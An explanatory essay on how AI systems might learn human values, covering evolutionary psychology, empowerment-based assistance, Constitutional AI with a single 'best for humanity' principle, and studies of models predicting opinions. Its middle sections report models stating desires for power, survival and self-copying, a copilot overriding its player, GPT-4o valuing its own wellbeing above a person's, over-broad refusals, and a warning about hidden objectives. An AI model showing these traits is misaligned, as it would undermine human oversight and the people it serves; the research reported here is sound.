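Miriam's −100 for flu is itself the result of a calculation. Perhaps −60 comes from feeling ill and −40 from missing her sister's wedding. The wedding matters partly for its own sake and partly because staying away would hurt her sister. Each step replaces one value with others, until we reach something she values for no further reason. De Font-Reaulx quotes the philosopher David Hume on a man who exercises for his health and wants health because sickness is painful, but can't say why he hates pain.

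These intrinsic terms must be supplied to the formula as inputs, and leaving one out has the same effect as setting it to zero. A planner with information only about soil and drainage would therefore conclude that the residents don't care which way their dead face.

Intrinsic values can also begin as instrumental ones. Sotala suggests that people come to value some things for their own sake because similar situations have rewarded them before. Bad feelings can spread in a similar way, as when someone who is afraid of snakes turns down a trip to the zoo, then starts to dread any occasion where a friend might suggest one. So how a preference started may not show what it depends on now. The town's first graves may have faced the hill because the ground was easier to dig that way, but the founders' descendants might still object to graves facing another direction, even if the soil there were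 just as soft.

### Basic values from evolution

One way to supply the missing terms is to ask what natural selection would have made people value. Animals can't observe how many descendants their actions will produce, so they can't pursue that number directly. As Sotala explains, selection favours animals that find rewarding whatever used to help their ancestors survive and reproduce. Given enough facts about ancestral life, a theory of evolution might predict what people find rewarding today.

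Dearnaley builds on this idea in *Grounding Value Learning in Evolutionary Psychology*. He proposes that AI systems already motivated to learn human values should take them to be the preferences humans evolved to have. His examples include flowers, parks, seashores, honesty and temperatures around 75°F (24°C). Some evolved preferences serve the individual, such as wanting all the money in the bank. Others are compromises that let people live together, such as accepting that most of the money belongs to somebody else. The theory might also explain why people who evolved to love sugar and fat when both were scarce now eat enough of them to become ill.

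Dearnaley claims only that this would give a partial ordering, which ranks some pairs of outcomes but not others. Evolved moral intuitions clearly rank human extinction below almost everything else. But they don't settle how far a society should favour individual freedom over group cohesion, because a flexible species does best by adapting its societies to their circumstances. They offer little or no guidance on matters far from ancestral life, such as the geography of Jupiter's moons.

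Suppose a planner compares extinction, a society that favours freedom and one that favours cohesion. Evolution would give only a partial ordering, with extinction below both societies. Utilities of 0, 9 and 5 respectively fit that ordering, and so do 0, 5 and 9, but 9, 5 and 0 don't. The ordering doesn't determine which society is better, though the residents might care a great deal about that.

Even the partial ordering has mostly not been worked out yet. Dearnaley admits that much of evolutionary psychology consists of plausible stories that are easier to invent than to test. Completing the project would mean nearly solving the field for humans, and probably neurology and psychology as well. Testing the stories also takes data about people, so in practice the method would combine derivation with inference. Evolution also produced a readiness to learn. Dearnaley points out that people aren't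 born afraid of snakes, but recognise them as a category and quickly learn from their culture which ones to fear. A planner that knows about this readiness would still have to find out what a particular culture has taught.

One reader of the essay objected that human values conflict too much to serve as a standard, and that copying them into an AI could be dangerous because they include ambition and a taste for dominance. Dearnaley replied that he means only the values that the great majority share, and that an aligned AI should care about human survival without wanting to preserve itself. The reader also objected that the theory would lead to tribalism, because people evolved to favour their own tribe. Dearnaley answered that in a world of eight billion people with nuclear weapons, it makes sense to treat the whole species as the tribe. This is sensible advice, but it comes from reflecting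 on people's evolved preferences, which don't imply it on their own.

Another reader said the proposal still needs something like coherent extrapolated volition to handle new situations. Dearnaley largely agreed, and would use a version of it for cases such as the taste for sugar, an evolved preference that now harms the people who have it.

Experiments also suggest that people don't reliably infer each other's basic motives, even though they share an evolutionary history. In *Inferring Hidden Motives* (Stanley, Zhang and Lewis, 2025), participants chose between two ways of dividing payoffs with another person, and predicted other people's choices. The other person couldn't respond within a round, which removed much of the strategic reason to be generous. Most people gave some weight to a stranger's payoff but about nine times as much to their own. They also disliked being ahead of the other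 person more than being behind. The participants who made predictions correctly expected self-interest to dominate at first, but wrongly expected people to mind being behind more than being ahead.

The study's design shows how easily a system can miss a basic value. When someone divides a fixed sum with a poorer person, giving her more both helps her and narrows the gap between them, so an observer can't tell which the giver cares about. But if the giver gets 4 either way and can give the other person 4 or 5, someone who only wants to help will choose 5 and someone who only wants equality will choose 4. Stanley and colleagues warn that a model with no separate term for helping will misclassify concern for others as a dislike of inequality. They compared 526 formulas and chose one with seven parameters, so their estimates come from data rather than from a theory of what people ought to have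 evolved to want.

### Helping without knowing the goal

The empowerment approach tries to do without the intrinsic terms by widening a person's options. In *AvE*, Du and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that controls four doors. One is too small for the person to get through, and two lead to the same place. Opening all four empowers her no more than opening one usable door to each place, because empowerment depends on how many different situations she can reach.

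Assisting through empowerment can work better than guessing a person's goal. In one experiment, Du and colleagues trapped a simulated person in the middle of a grid with four heavy blocks that only the assistant could move. An assistant that inferred her goal from her movements always succeeded when it considered only two possible goals and one of them was right. When her real goal wasn't on its list, it succeeded in 55% of trials. Sometimes it pushed a block onto the goal, and she waited next to it, giving the assistant no further clues. The empowerment assistant always succeeded, but she took 4.8 steps on average, compared with 2.6 when the other assistant had a short list that included her goal.

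In *Learning Altruistic Behaviours in Reinforcement Learning without External Rewards*, Franzmeyer, Malinowski and Henriques (2021) based a similar method on the idea that agents with very different goals often need the same things, such as resources and continued existence. They cite a proof that, under certain conditions, most possible reward functions favour actions that keep more options open. In a simulated game of tag, helpers that tried to increase another player's choices protected that player better than helpers trained on the player's own reward.

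Some goals are exceptions. Franzmeyer and colleagues also tested a helper whose partner wanted an apple at the end of a dead-end corridor. Entering a dead end reduces the number of places one can quickly reach, so a helper that looked only a short way ahead blocked the entrance. With their method, the helper no longer did this when it looked further ahead. With the method from *AvE*, the helper left the corridor clear when it looked one step ahead but blocked it when it looked three or twelve steps ahead.

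A study with real people had a similar problem. Twenty volunteers tried to land a simulated spacecraft with help from an automatic copilot. Du and colleagues rewarded the copilot for successful landings, and adding a small bonus for empowerment raised the success rate from 17% to 33%. When the bonus was too large, the copilot tended to override the player, who wanted to land, and hover instead, because a hovering craft can still reach many landing sites.

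People sometimes want fewer options. Someone who resolves every morning not to eat cake might ask the baker to stop selling it to her. An assistant that only tried to widen her choices would undermine that request by finding her another baker. Similarly, a graveyard that the council could later turn into a car park leaves more options open than one where building is banned forever, but many families would prefer the ban because it rules out the car park.

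Later research has moved away from widening every option. *Learning to Assist Humans without Inferring Rewards* uses data on people's behaviour to help them reach the situations they seem to want, which should help with cases like the dead end. *When Assisting One Disempowers Another* (2025) considers bystanders, whose options may shrink as the assisted person's grow. If the planner let one resident lock the gate to the shared pasture, that resident would have more control and her neighbours less. Somebody would then have to decide whose options count for more, which brings back the problem of voting weights.

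### Sorting preferences by their source

One way to test how much a preference depends on intrinsic terms is to ask whether a being would still have it if its basic values were replaced with others picked at random. A wish for a road out of town would usually survive, because roads are useful for many purposes. A wish to be free of pain might not, but many animals share it because their bodies work in similar ways. A wish for one's mother's grave to face the hill would probably disappear, and cows do not share it.

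| Source of the preference | Examples | What a planner could derive | What it would need data for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usefulness for almost any goal | Staying alive, having resources, being able to leave | That nearly every agent wants it | Exceptions, such as patients who would rather die than depend on a breathing tube |
| A body like those of other animals | Warmth, water, relief from pain | The general pattern | Details, such as the temperature at which a horse asks for a blanket |
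| An intrinsic term found only in humans | Burial customs, a Liverpool win | Very little | Almost everything |

Bodily preferences can be easy to predict from what a body needs. Sotala describes rats that normally dislike intense salt but started wanting it when they became short of salt, before they had tasted it in that state. A physiologist who had never seen a rat eat might have guessed this from what salt does in the body. She could not have guessed in a similar way that people care which team wins a football match, though she could have learned it quickly by watching fans.

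Many preferences have several sources, so it is better to sort the terms in the formula than whole preferences. Suppose a resident values a fireplace at 65: 20 because it is useful in a power cut, 30 for the warmth, and 15 because her family has always told stories around it. She values a heat pump at 55, with 15 for its usefulness and 40 for the warmth. A planner with no information about the stories would score the fireplace at 50 and install the heat pump. The missing 15 would make no difference if the only alternative were a house with no heating, which scores 0. The planner could therefore be right that she dreads a burst dam, where the difference in value is large, and still be wrong about her fireplace, where it is small.

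## Giving a model one general principle

The planner missed the fireplace because nobody had told it about the stories. Developers of language models have the same problem on a much larger scale, since no list of instructions could cover everything that matters to users. They could instead give the model a single broad principle, such as doing what is best for humanity, and let it work out what the principle requires in each case. This has worked better in tests than one might expect, but it is hard to tell how much of the success is due to the principle.

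### How a written principle trains a model

In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people compare a model's answers. Constitutional AI, a method that the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2022, has a model make many of these comparisons instead, guided by a written list of principles called a constitution. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, describe a version with five steps:

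1. People or a model write a large number of questions.
2. A model writes two answers to each question.
3. A judging model reads the question, both answers and a principle, and gives the probability that each answer is the better one.
4. Another model, called a preference model, learns to score answers in line with those judgments.
5. The developers train the final assistant to write answers that score highly.

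Suppose a user asks how to lay out a new graveyard. One answer recommends lining the graves up along the slope, and the other recommends asking the families first. If the judge gives the second answer an 80% chance of being better for humanity, the preference model learns to score it higher. Under the usual formula for pairwise choices, the scores would differ by ln(0.8/0.2), or about 1.4. Nobody has to read either answer, but people do contribute the principle and the enormous amount of writing that the judge was trained to predict.

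### "Do what's best for humanity"

Kundu and colleagues, who worked at Anthropic, wanted to know whether one general principle could replace a list of specific ones. They started with five traits that might be dangerous in a more capable system. Four were statements by the model that it wants power, wants to survive, wants to copy itself or has a right to its own identity, and the fifth was a preference for risk. As a baseline, they wrote a detailed constitution with four principles for each trait. The general constitution had a single theme, the good of humanity, in nine wordings. The judge saw one wording at random for each comparison, because earlier work had found that varying the wording gave more reliable results.

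The judge had 175 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training. For the main general version, it compared answers to 97,706 questions. The researchers then tested the resulting preference models on nine sets of roughly a thousand questions each. A typical question tested whether the assistant would say it should shape the world's politics and economy to serve its own goals. A preference model passed if it scored the harmless answer above the risky one, so guessing would usually be right about half the time.

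The largest general model did nearly as well on some traits as the one trained on the detailed list, but somewhat worse on average. It did worst on claims to an identity of its own, where it preferred the harmless answer only about 60% of the time. Kundu and colleagues suggest that this trait is less closely connected to what is good for humanity. It is easier to see how an AI that wants power could harm people than how one that wants to define itself could.

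The researchers trained preference models with 6.4, 13, 22, 52 and 175 billion parameters on the same judgments, and the general principle seemed to work for these traits only at the largest size. The large model made all the judgments, so the smaller models were trained on good judgments but still did not learn the pattern.

More surprisingly, the large general model judged ordinary harms, such as abusive language or advice on breaking the law, better than a model trained on human ratings of helpfulness and harmlessness. The test used 500 questions where four people had agreed which answer was less harmful. The general model's training had included no examples aimed at these harms.

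Kundu and colleagues then used the preference models to train assistants. When they added human ratings of helpfulness to the general principle, the assistant was about as helpful as one trained with Anthropic's standard constitution, and nearly as harmless. It also expressed much less interest in power and survival. Training on the principle alone didn't make the assistant useful, because it became evasive after about 250 steps.

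Both general assistants also avoided taking sides. When asked whether they would say that society should welcome immigrants, they declined to give an opinion, and the one with helpfulness training said that people should decide such questions. This may be good behaviour for an assistant. But because the assistants had mostly learned to leave such questions to others, the experiment shows little about whether a model can work out what is best for humanity when people disagree.

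The principle was also less general than its short name suggests. Three of the nine wordings were about the AI's own interests or desires, and three more were about which answer posed less threat or risk to humanity. The training questions were developed from the same five traits that the tests covered. It is therefore not very surprising that the assistants stopped expressing a desire for power. The result on ordinary harms is better evidence of generalisation, because neither the wordings nor the questions targeted those harms.

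The paper concludes that general principles can replace part of a long list, but that specific ones give finer control. But long lists can be very repetitive. In *C3AI*, Kyrychenko, Zhou and colleagues (2025) cut a constitution from 58 principles to 15 and found that a model trained on the shorter version still did well on safety tests. They also found that principles describing good behaviour matched human preferences better than ones describing bad behaviour, but that trained models followed the negative ones more reliably.

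### One line against a rulebook

Later researchers used the one-line rule as a baseline for testing longer ones. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (Sermanet, Majumdar and colleagues, 2025) studied models that might control robots. One of its tests drew on injury reports from about 100 American hospitals. A model read about a situation, such as a man slicing carrots on a mandoline, and an instruction, such as forgetting to use the guard. It then judged whether the instruction was undesirable, and the researchers compared its answers with human ones.

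For *SciFi-Benchmark*, Sermanet, Majumdar and Sindhwani (2025) built similar questions from the decisions that robots and computers face in films and novels. In one, a spaceship's computer has to decide whether to let a crew member back in. The main results cover 189 possible answers on which all the human raters agreed. The fictional machines' own decisions matched human judgment only 21.2% of the time.

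In both studies, the rules were in the model's prompt, the text it is given before answering, and were not used to train it. The table shows the percentage of answers from Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro that agreed with the human raters.

| Rules in the prompt | Injuries | Science fiction | Science fiction, with good and bad reversed |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 89.7 | 79.4 | 23.3 |
| "Do what is best for humanity" | 91.1 | 91.0 | 44.4 |
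| Isaac Asimov's three laws of robotics | 87.6 | 91.0 | 70.9 |
| Six rules written by a model | 94.7 | not reported | not reported |
| 128 rules written by a model and revised ten times | not reported | 91.5 | 92.3 |

On the injury questions, the one-line rule added 1.4 points. The set has 163 human labels, so that is about two answers. The rule appears to have helped much more with science fiction, but some of that gain probably came from an easier question. A model with rules was asked whether an action violated them, while a model without rules was asked whether the action was desirable, which is vaguer.

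### Where the content comes from

The last column of the table is more informative. It shows what happened when the researchers told the model to treat good as bad and bad as good, but to keep following its rules strictly. Agreement under the one-line rule fell from 91.0% to 44.4%, which is worse than guessing, while agreement under the 128 rules hardly changed.

An example in both papers makes the reason fairly clear. A robot can check whether it has obeyed a rule against leaving a fenced area without any idea of what is good, but it needs one to check whether it has obeyed a rule to do what is best for humanity. If the model's sense of good is reversed, its reading of the second rule is reversed too. The long constitution held up better because it contained more of the answers, but it was about 309,000 characters long, roughly the length of a short novel.

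Even a rule with no content can score fairly well. On the full robot benchmark, which includes images and dilemmas as well as injuries, the model scored 76.1% with a one-line constitution called "You Decide", 86.3% with "Do no harm", and 83.6% with no rules. Sermanet and colleagues acknowledge that the high scores of such short rules may reflect the underlying model more than the rules.

Kundu and colleagues raise the same concern about their own experiment, calling it a potentially huge problem that their method leaves the AI to interpret "good for humanity". The interpretation will depend on culture and will probably vary with language and period, because it comes in some complicated way from the text the model was trained on.

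A judge applying a vague law does something similar. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (Caputo, 2026) compares training data to precedent, the earlier decisions that guide a judge in a new case. A law against "unreasonable" noise may be only a sentence long, but a judge can apply it because other courts have already ruled on barking dogs and church bells. Someone who saw only the law and her rulings might think she had derived them all from the word "unreasonable".

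The success of one-line principles isn't evidence that a model can derive what people want from a principle alone. The model has read what millions of people wrote about power, cruelty and kitchen accidents, and it may use the principle mainly to select which part of that knowledge to apply, which would still be inference from data. A clean test would need a model that had never read people's moral conclusions but still understood the question. It is hard to see how anyone could build one, because people's views about what is good appear in almost everything they write.

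For many purposes, a town planner that learned from its reading that people dislike floods is as useful as one that derived it from the principle. The difference matters where little has been written or the writing is biased. The families in the old town may never have written down which way their dead should face, and the planner can't work that out from "do what is best for humanity". Its best response would be to ask them, which is what it learned to favour in training.

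### Whether general principles reach animals

A principle about humanity doesn't mention cattle or hens, so a model following it might give weight to their welfare only as far as people care about them. How a model interprets a wider principle, such as fairness to all who can suffer, depends on what people have written about animals, because animals have written nothing themselves.

In *Speciesism in AI*, Jotautaitė, Caviola and colleagues (2025) tested how models judge the treatment of animals. They had a model generate 1,003 first-person statements that express speciesism (discrimination on the basis of species) in everyday ways, such as enthusiasm for a pigskin jacket or for goose liver however it is made. Three reviewers checked the statements, which cover 44 species and reflect attitudes common in the English-speaking West. The set excludes cats and dogs because they have more protection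 there.

The researchers asked 17 models whether each statement was speciesist and, separately, whether it was morally wrong. On average, the models called 86% of the statements speciesist but only 34% wrong. More capable models were not consistently more critical. Three successive versions of Claude Sonnet, from 3.5 to 4, condemned 30%, 19% and 21% of the statements.

| Use of the animal | Statements judged morally wrong |
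|---|---|
| Meat | 28% |
| Leather | 30% |
| Hunting | 38% |
| Fur | 49% |

This ordering is hard to derive from equal consideration. The principle could justify treating fur and meat differently if one caused more suffering or met a more important human need, but a mink's interest in not being frustrated doesn't depend on what people do with its body. Jotautaitė and colleagues point out that the pattern broadly follows Western custom, in which eating meat is normal and many places ban or restrict fur. Models also condemned 69% of the statements about rabbits but only 27% of those about sheep. Rabbits are often pets in the West, which may explain some of the gap.

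The benchmark has weaknesses. Every statement in it is speciesist by design, so a model that labeled everything speciesist would get a perfect score for recognition. A low rate of condemnation is a failure only to someone who thinks the statements are wrong, and most people who eat meat don't. A model that would call wearing leather wrong might also avoid condemning a user for liking a leather jacket. These weaknesses don't explain the difference between fur and meat as easily, because the same models answered the same question about both.

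The researchers also compared models with people, using tests from psychology. Seven models expressed slightly less speciesism than people when asked about it directly. But in a dilemma where two boats were sinking and only one could be saved, the models were more likely than people to save one human instead of several animals. Other dilemmas varied the mental abilities of the human and the animal. The models showed no preference for either species when these abilities were equal, and tended to save the animal when it was more capable. Jotautaitė and colleagues tentatively suggest that models give more weight to mental ability than to species. Singer would still object if this led models to give less weight to equal pain in a less intelligent animal.

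In a third set of tests, models often helped justify harming farmed animals but refused to do so for other animals. All the models in the study date from mid-2025 or earlier, so newer ones may behave differently.

A general rule can also apply to more cases than its users intended. Sermanet and colleagues tested a model that watched a video feed and checked instructions against a constitution, which included a rule against harming living things. The model correctly objected to using a knife on somebody's hand, but it also objected to cutting an egg. The researchers don't consider this a real failure, because people disagree about whether using animals for food is wrong. The rule didn't specify whether an egg counts as a living thing, or whether eating it is a good enough reason to harm it.

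### Exchange rates between lives

A model that compares lives must give them relative weights, even if nobody has chosen any. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tried to work out these weights. They repeatedly asked models which of two outcomes they preferred, then looked for the set of utilities that best predicted the answers. Larger models' answers were more consistent with a single set of utilities.

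To compare groups of people, the researchers varied the number of lives at stake and fitted a curve for each group:

U(N) = a ln N + b

U(N) is the utility of saving N lives, and a and b are numbers estimated from the model's choices. The exchange rate between two groups is the number of lives in one that has the same utility as one life in the other. If a is 0.5 for both groups and b is 1.15 higher for the first, then N lives in the second group have the same utility as one life in the first when 0.5 ln N = 1.15, so N is about 10.

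The researchers reported roughly this rate for GPT-4o, an OpenAI model whose choices implied that saving one person in Japan was worth as much as saving about ten in the United States. Its choices also implied that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American, and no developer would have written either preference into a constitution.

The size of these rates is less certain than the unevenness of the choices. Because N depends exponentially on the gap in b, small errors in the gap have large effects on N. In the example, reducing the gap from 1.15 to 0.8 would cut the rate from ten to five. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised the more basic objection that the method forces a choice. When they let GPT-4o answer neutrally, it usually did. The blogger Arctotherium repeated the exercise with newer models in October 2025 and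 again found unequal rates in most of them, but this replication also forced a choice.

A forced choice provides some information, since a system that allocates ambulances can't always answer that it has no preference. But a slight preference that appears only when the model is forced to choose is poor evidence that it would sacrifice ten people for one. The experiments are better evidence that models can learn to give people's lives unequal weight without anyone intending it. They give no reason to think that those weights are correct or reflect what the people concerned would want.

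### Stating the values and deferring the numbers

If the moral weights that models absorb are unreliable and nobody knows the right ones, developers might state only the values behind them. A 2026 proposal for "minimum viable values" takes this approach to animals. Developers would build in compassion and fairness towards animals, and leave more capable future systems to settle questions of quantity, such as how much a hen's suffering counts relative to a person's.

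Giving a model a general principle has an advantage because the welfare estimates are so uncertain. Rethink Priorities calls its own welfare ranges placeholders, so a developer who built one into a model would be treating a placeholder as a fact. A system designed to give weight to hens' welfare and to treat the estimates as uncertain could revise them as the evidence improved.

But even if the weights are left for later, the planner has to give the sunny patch of ground to the resident or to the hens this year, and either choice implies a range of weights. A later system may do no better if it inherits the habit of condemning fur more than meat, since more intelligence may only help it defend that habit more skilfully. The proposal works only if compassion and fairness are strong enough to correct what the system has learned from custom.

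Nate Soares, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, gives a reason not to leave out the values themselves. In *Cosmopolitan values don't come free* (2023), he says he would welcome a future full of strange artificial or alien minds enjoying themselves in ways he could barely understand. He worries that an AI would not care whether anyone enjoyed anything. People's concern for beings unlike themselves came from the particular way humans evolved, and he sees no reason to expect it in a mind that developed differently unless somebody works to put it there.

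This is an argument against relying on intelligence alone to produce compassion, and it partly supports the proposal to have people state compassion at the start. Language models complicate the argument because they learn from people's writing, which contains a good deal of concern for strangers and animals, so they can describe compassion very well. Soares's point still applies, since describing a value is different from acting on it when nobody is checking. Kundu and colleagues also warn that removing the signs of a bad trait from a model's behaviour may not make the model safer, especially if later systems can tell their stated objectives from hidden ones. Adding "compassion" to a constitution would therefore be only the first step, and it would be harder to find out whether training had instilled it.

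### What developers publish

The constitution Anthropic published for Claude in January 2026 relies more on judgment than on rules. Anthropic explains in it that rules can't anticipate every situation and that training a model to follow a narrow rule may teach it the wrong lesson. For example, a model that always had to recommend professional help in emotional conversations, even when this wasn't useful to the person, might learn to care more about protecting itself than about helping. The constitution absolutely prohibits a few things, including helping to make weapons capable of mass casualties. Otherwise, Claude is expected to weigh many considerations, including the interests of non-human beings that matter morally.

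OpenAI's Model Spec, a public description of how its models should behave, depends more on an order of authority. Users and developers can change some of its defaults, but they can't override its most basic rules. The 2025 version's approach is nearly the opposite of training a model only on the company's goal of benefiting humanity. The spec treats that goal as too broad to settle what a model should do in difficult cases. Models should use it to help interpret the more specific principles, but should not pursue it directly unless told to.

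Anthropic's approach gives animals a more explicit place, but the constitution doesn't say how much their interests should count. If the town's planner were built on Claude, it would have a reason to consider the hens when it allocated the sunny patch. But unless somebody told it how much weight to give them, its judgment would come largely from the writing of people, most of whom eat chicken.

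## What human text reveals about what people want

A language model learns from an enormous record of people writing about what they want. They describe their preferences in diaries and letters to the council, argue about them in newspapers and online, and leave evidence of acting on them in wills, recipes and court records. Much of this is testimony, so predicting preferences from it is inference from data, even if nobody has asked the people concerned. This requires inferring what the writers wanted from their words, and then what other people want, including those who may have written nothing.

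Models have predicted average opinions best and individual opinions worst. The prediction a planner needs depends on the decision. The town's AI planner might need only the residents' average opinion to decide whether the new graveyard should have a wall. It needs to know how opinions are spread to decide how many plots should face the hill, and it needs a resident's own answer to decide where that resident's mother should be buried.

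### The average answer

In *Can AI language models replace human participants?*, Dillion, Tandon and colleagues (2023) tested GPT-3.5, an early OpenAI model, on 464 short descriptions of good and bad behaviour, from yelling at a waiter to saving someone from a car. The model's moral ratings correlated at 0.95 with people's average ratings. Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely two sets of numbers rise and fall together. The researchers had doubted that a model could do this, and they called their result a single anecdote.

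Two sets of ratings can correlate perfectly without matching. If people rate three acts −1, 0 and 1, and a model rates them −4, 0 and 4, the correlation is 1. *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (Ohio State University, 2026) describes a similar result from a study led by Matthew Grizzard. The ratings of two OpenAI models correlated highly with those of 940 people, but differed clearly from them in 52 of 60 situations. The models tended to rate good acts higher than people did, and bad acts lower.

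Another worry is that a model may match people's judgments only on familiar examples. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues, 2025) tested this by rewording 30 of the earlier scenarios, changing a few words in each, sometimes only a single letter, to alter the meaning greatly. The researchers randomly assigned 374 Americans to rate either the original or the reworded versions on a scale from −4 to 4, and gave both versions to four models. The table shows average ratings from people and GPT-4o-mini.

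| Original | Reworded | People, before and after | GPT-4o-mini, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Campaigning to free wrongfully convicted prisoners | Rightfully convicted prisoners | 2.60, −1.35 | 3.86, 3.81 |
| Finding a briefcase and looking for its owner | Looking for its key | 3.36, −0.47 | 3.64, 3.74 |
| Cutting off an elder's beard to shame him | To shave him | −2.94, 0.48 | −3.90, −3.82 |
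| Setting traps for stray cats | For rats | −2.78, 1.24 | −3.96, −1.59 |

Across all 30 scenarios, the rewording moved people's ratings by an average of 2.20 points and GPT-4o-mini's by 0.42. All four models' ratings correlated with people's at 0.97 to 0.99 on the original scenarios, but only at 0.46 to 0.64 on the reworded ones. The ratings of the best two models, Llama 3.1 and Centaur, moved by 1.18 and 1.25 points. Centaur is a version of Llama trained on about 10 million human responses from psychology experiments, but the extra training made little difference.

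Dillion, Liu and colleagues reply in *LLMs Can Better Capture Human Judgments* (2026) that many of the new scenarios make little sense. In one, somebody rescues a tree from an injured kitten, and in another, somebody closes a lift door on an elderly mosquito. It isn't clear what would count as a good prediction of people's reactions to these. They also cite evidence that larger models are generally less sensitive to small changes in wording, and the models in the rewording test all date from 2025 or earlier.

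This criticism is fair for the kitten and mosquito scenarios, but the one about rightfully convicted prisoners isn't confusing. Random variation in people's answers can't explain the gap either. People disagreed more about the reworded scenarios, but with nearly 190 raters for each version, the averages should be accurate to within a few tenths of a point. GPT-4o-mini appears to have rated the familiar phrase instead of the act described. The town's planner could make a similar mistake with the graves, because everything the residents have written about them dates from when facing east also meant facing the hill.

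### The spread of answers

An average can hide disagreement. If half the residents want the graveyard walled and half want it open, their average preference is neutral. The 2023 paper warned that a model can stand in for only one participant, because it tends to collapse many people's views into the most common one. Asking the model the same question a hundred times doesn't help much. If 60% of people would say yes, a model that usually gives the most likely answer will say yes far more than 60 times.

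Dillion and colleagues suggest asking a model directly for the spread of people's answers. Their 2026 study used 144 moral scenarios rated by 727 Americans and 38 questions about family values from a survey in 32 countries. Asking a model what share of people would choose each answer, or how widely the answers would vary, recovered the real spread better than asking it the same question repeatedly. The two models tested on the survey data had finished training before the data came out, so they could not have memorised the results. The models were also fairly good at predicting which questions would divide people, but poor at predicting when their own estimates would be wrong.

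A common way to score such predictions is the total variation distance,

d = ½ Σ |pᵢ − qᵢ|

where pᵢ is the share of people who really chose answer i and qᵢ is the predicted share. If 70% of residents want a wall and the model predicts 50%, d is ½ × (0.2 + 0.2) = 0.2, which means that a fifth of the predicted answers would have to change to match the real ones.

*Using AI to Simulate the Behaviour of European Populations* (2026) describes a system, small enough to run on a laptop, that predicts how different groups answer surveys. On new questions from families of surveys it had trained on, the distance between its predictions and the actual answers was 0.045, compared with 0.056 when using the national figure for every group. It got the direction of differences between groups right 84% of the time, counting predictions of no difference as half right. So it would be useful for estimating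 how many plots of each kind to prepare, although most of its accuracy came from the national figure, which pollsters had obtained by asking people.

### Five answers about a hill

Even a perfect estimate of the spread of views doesn't show which resident holds which view. Suppose five residents rate how much it matters to them that a grave faces the hill, from 1 (not at all) to 5 (a great deal), and two models predict their answers.

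| Resident | Real answer | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ada | 1 | 3 | 2 |
| Ben | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Cora | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Dan | 3 | 3 | 4 |
| Edith | 5 | 3 | 5 |

Both models are off by 0.8 points on average. The first model gets three of the five answers and the overall average exactly right, but it has learned nothing about how the residents differ. It is wrong only about Ada and Edith, the two residents whose answers differ from the rest. The second model gets only one answer right and overestimates the average, but it puts the residents in the right order, and its predictions have a correlation of 0.97 with their answers. A planner with a single hill-facing plot to allocate would do much better using the second model, and would give the plot to Edith.

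A model can easily achieve a low average error when most people give similar answers. To find out whether it has captured a person's views, researchers have to check whether it can tell her apart from other people, particularly if her views are unusual.

### Digital twins

In this field, a digital twin is a language model given detailed information about one person so that it can answer as that person would. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025) tested twins of 1,784 Americans in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*. They gave each twin its person's answers to more than 500 questions about personality, reasoning, money and background. The people and their twins then took part in 19 new studies with 164 outcomes, such as whether they would share a news article or apply for a job.

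The researchers measured accuracy by taking the average gap between the person's answer and the twin's, as a fraction of the scale, and subtracting it from 1. In the hill example, both models would score 1 − 0.8/4 = 0.8. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation across people between real and predicted answers.

| What the model had | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
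| The person's full record | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers, without a model | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Random answers score well because the scales are short, so a random guess is often close to the right answer. The language model achieved most of the improvement over chance before it had any information about the person. The 14 demographic facts, such as age, income and religion, added about one percentage point, and hundreds of further answers added almost nothing to accuracy. They did help the model tell people apart, but a correlation of 0.2 accounts for only about 4% of the variation between them. Newer models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, didn't improve the results.

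Peng and colleagues identify five ways in which the twins distorted the people they were meant to represent:

- They were too alike. Their answers varied less than people's on 154 of the 164 outcomes, and were closer to those of a model with no personal information than to those of their own humans.
- They relied on stereotypes. A twin with a full record usually answered much like one that had only the demographic facts.
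- They were more accurate for some groups than others, including people with more education and higher incomes.
- They leaned towards certain opinions. Twins were more trusting of other people than their humans were, and more willing to let algorithms make hiring decisions.
- They were too rational and too well informed. For example, they showed perfect knowledge on questions of fact that people often got wrong.

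The last distortion had an exception. People tend to stick with whatever option is preselected, and the twins did too in a famous experiment on this tendency, but not in a new experiment designed to show it. As in the rewording test, the models behaved most like people where the training text probably already described how people behave.

### Why another study reported 85%

A year earlier, *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) reported a much more encouraging result, which supporters of patient preference prediction often cite. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 Americans for two hours each about their lives and opinions. A language model then used each transcript to predict how that person would answer 177 questions from the General Social Survey, a long-running American study of attitudes. The model chose the same answer as the person 68.85% of the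 time. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81.25% of the time. The model therefore matched people's answers about 85% as often as they matched their own.

Dividing by people's own consistency is reasonable, since no model could be expected to predict an answer that changes from one fortnight to the next. But the division raises every score, including the score for always choosing the most common answer. In a later version of the study, which used the much newer Claude Opus 5.5, the most common answer was right 59.3% of the time, and people repeated their own answers 79.5% of the time. Someone who knew nothing about the individuals would therefore score 59.3/79.5, or about 0.75. With the interviews, the model was right 69.4% of the time. That is a real achievement, but halfway between the 59.3% baseline and people's 79.5% consistency sounds less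 impressive than 85%.

The two studies also calculated correlations differently. In 2024, Park and colleagues compared each person's real and predicted answers across questions. Peng and colleagues compared real and predicted answers to each question across people. Suppose nearly every resident gives clean water a 5, a bandstand a 3 and a longer walk to market a 1. A model that predicted 5, 3 and 1 for everybody would correlate almost perfectly with most residents' answers. But its predictions for any single question wouldn't correlate with answers across residents, because they wouldn't distinguish the few who like walking from everyone else.

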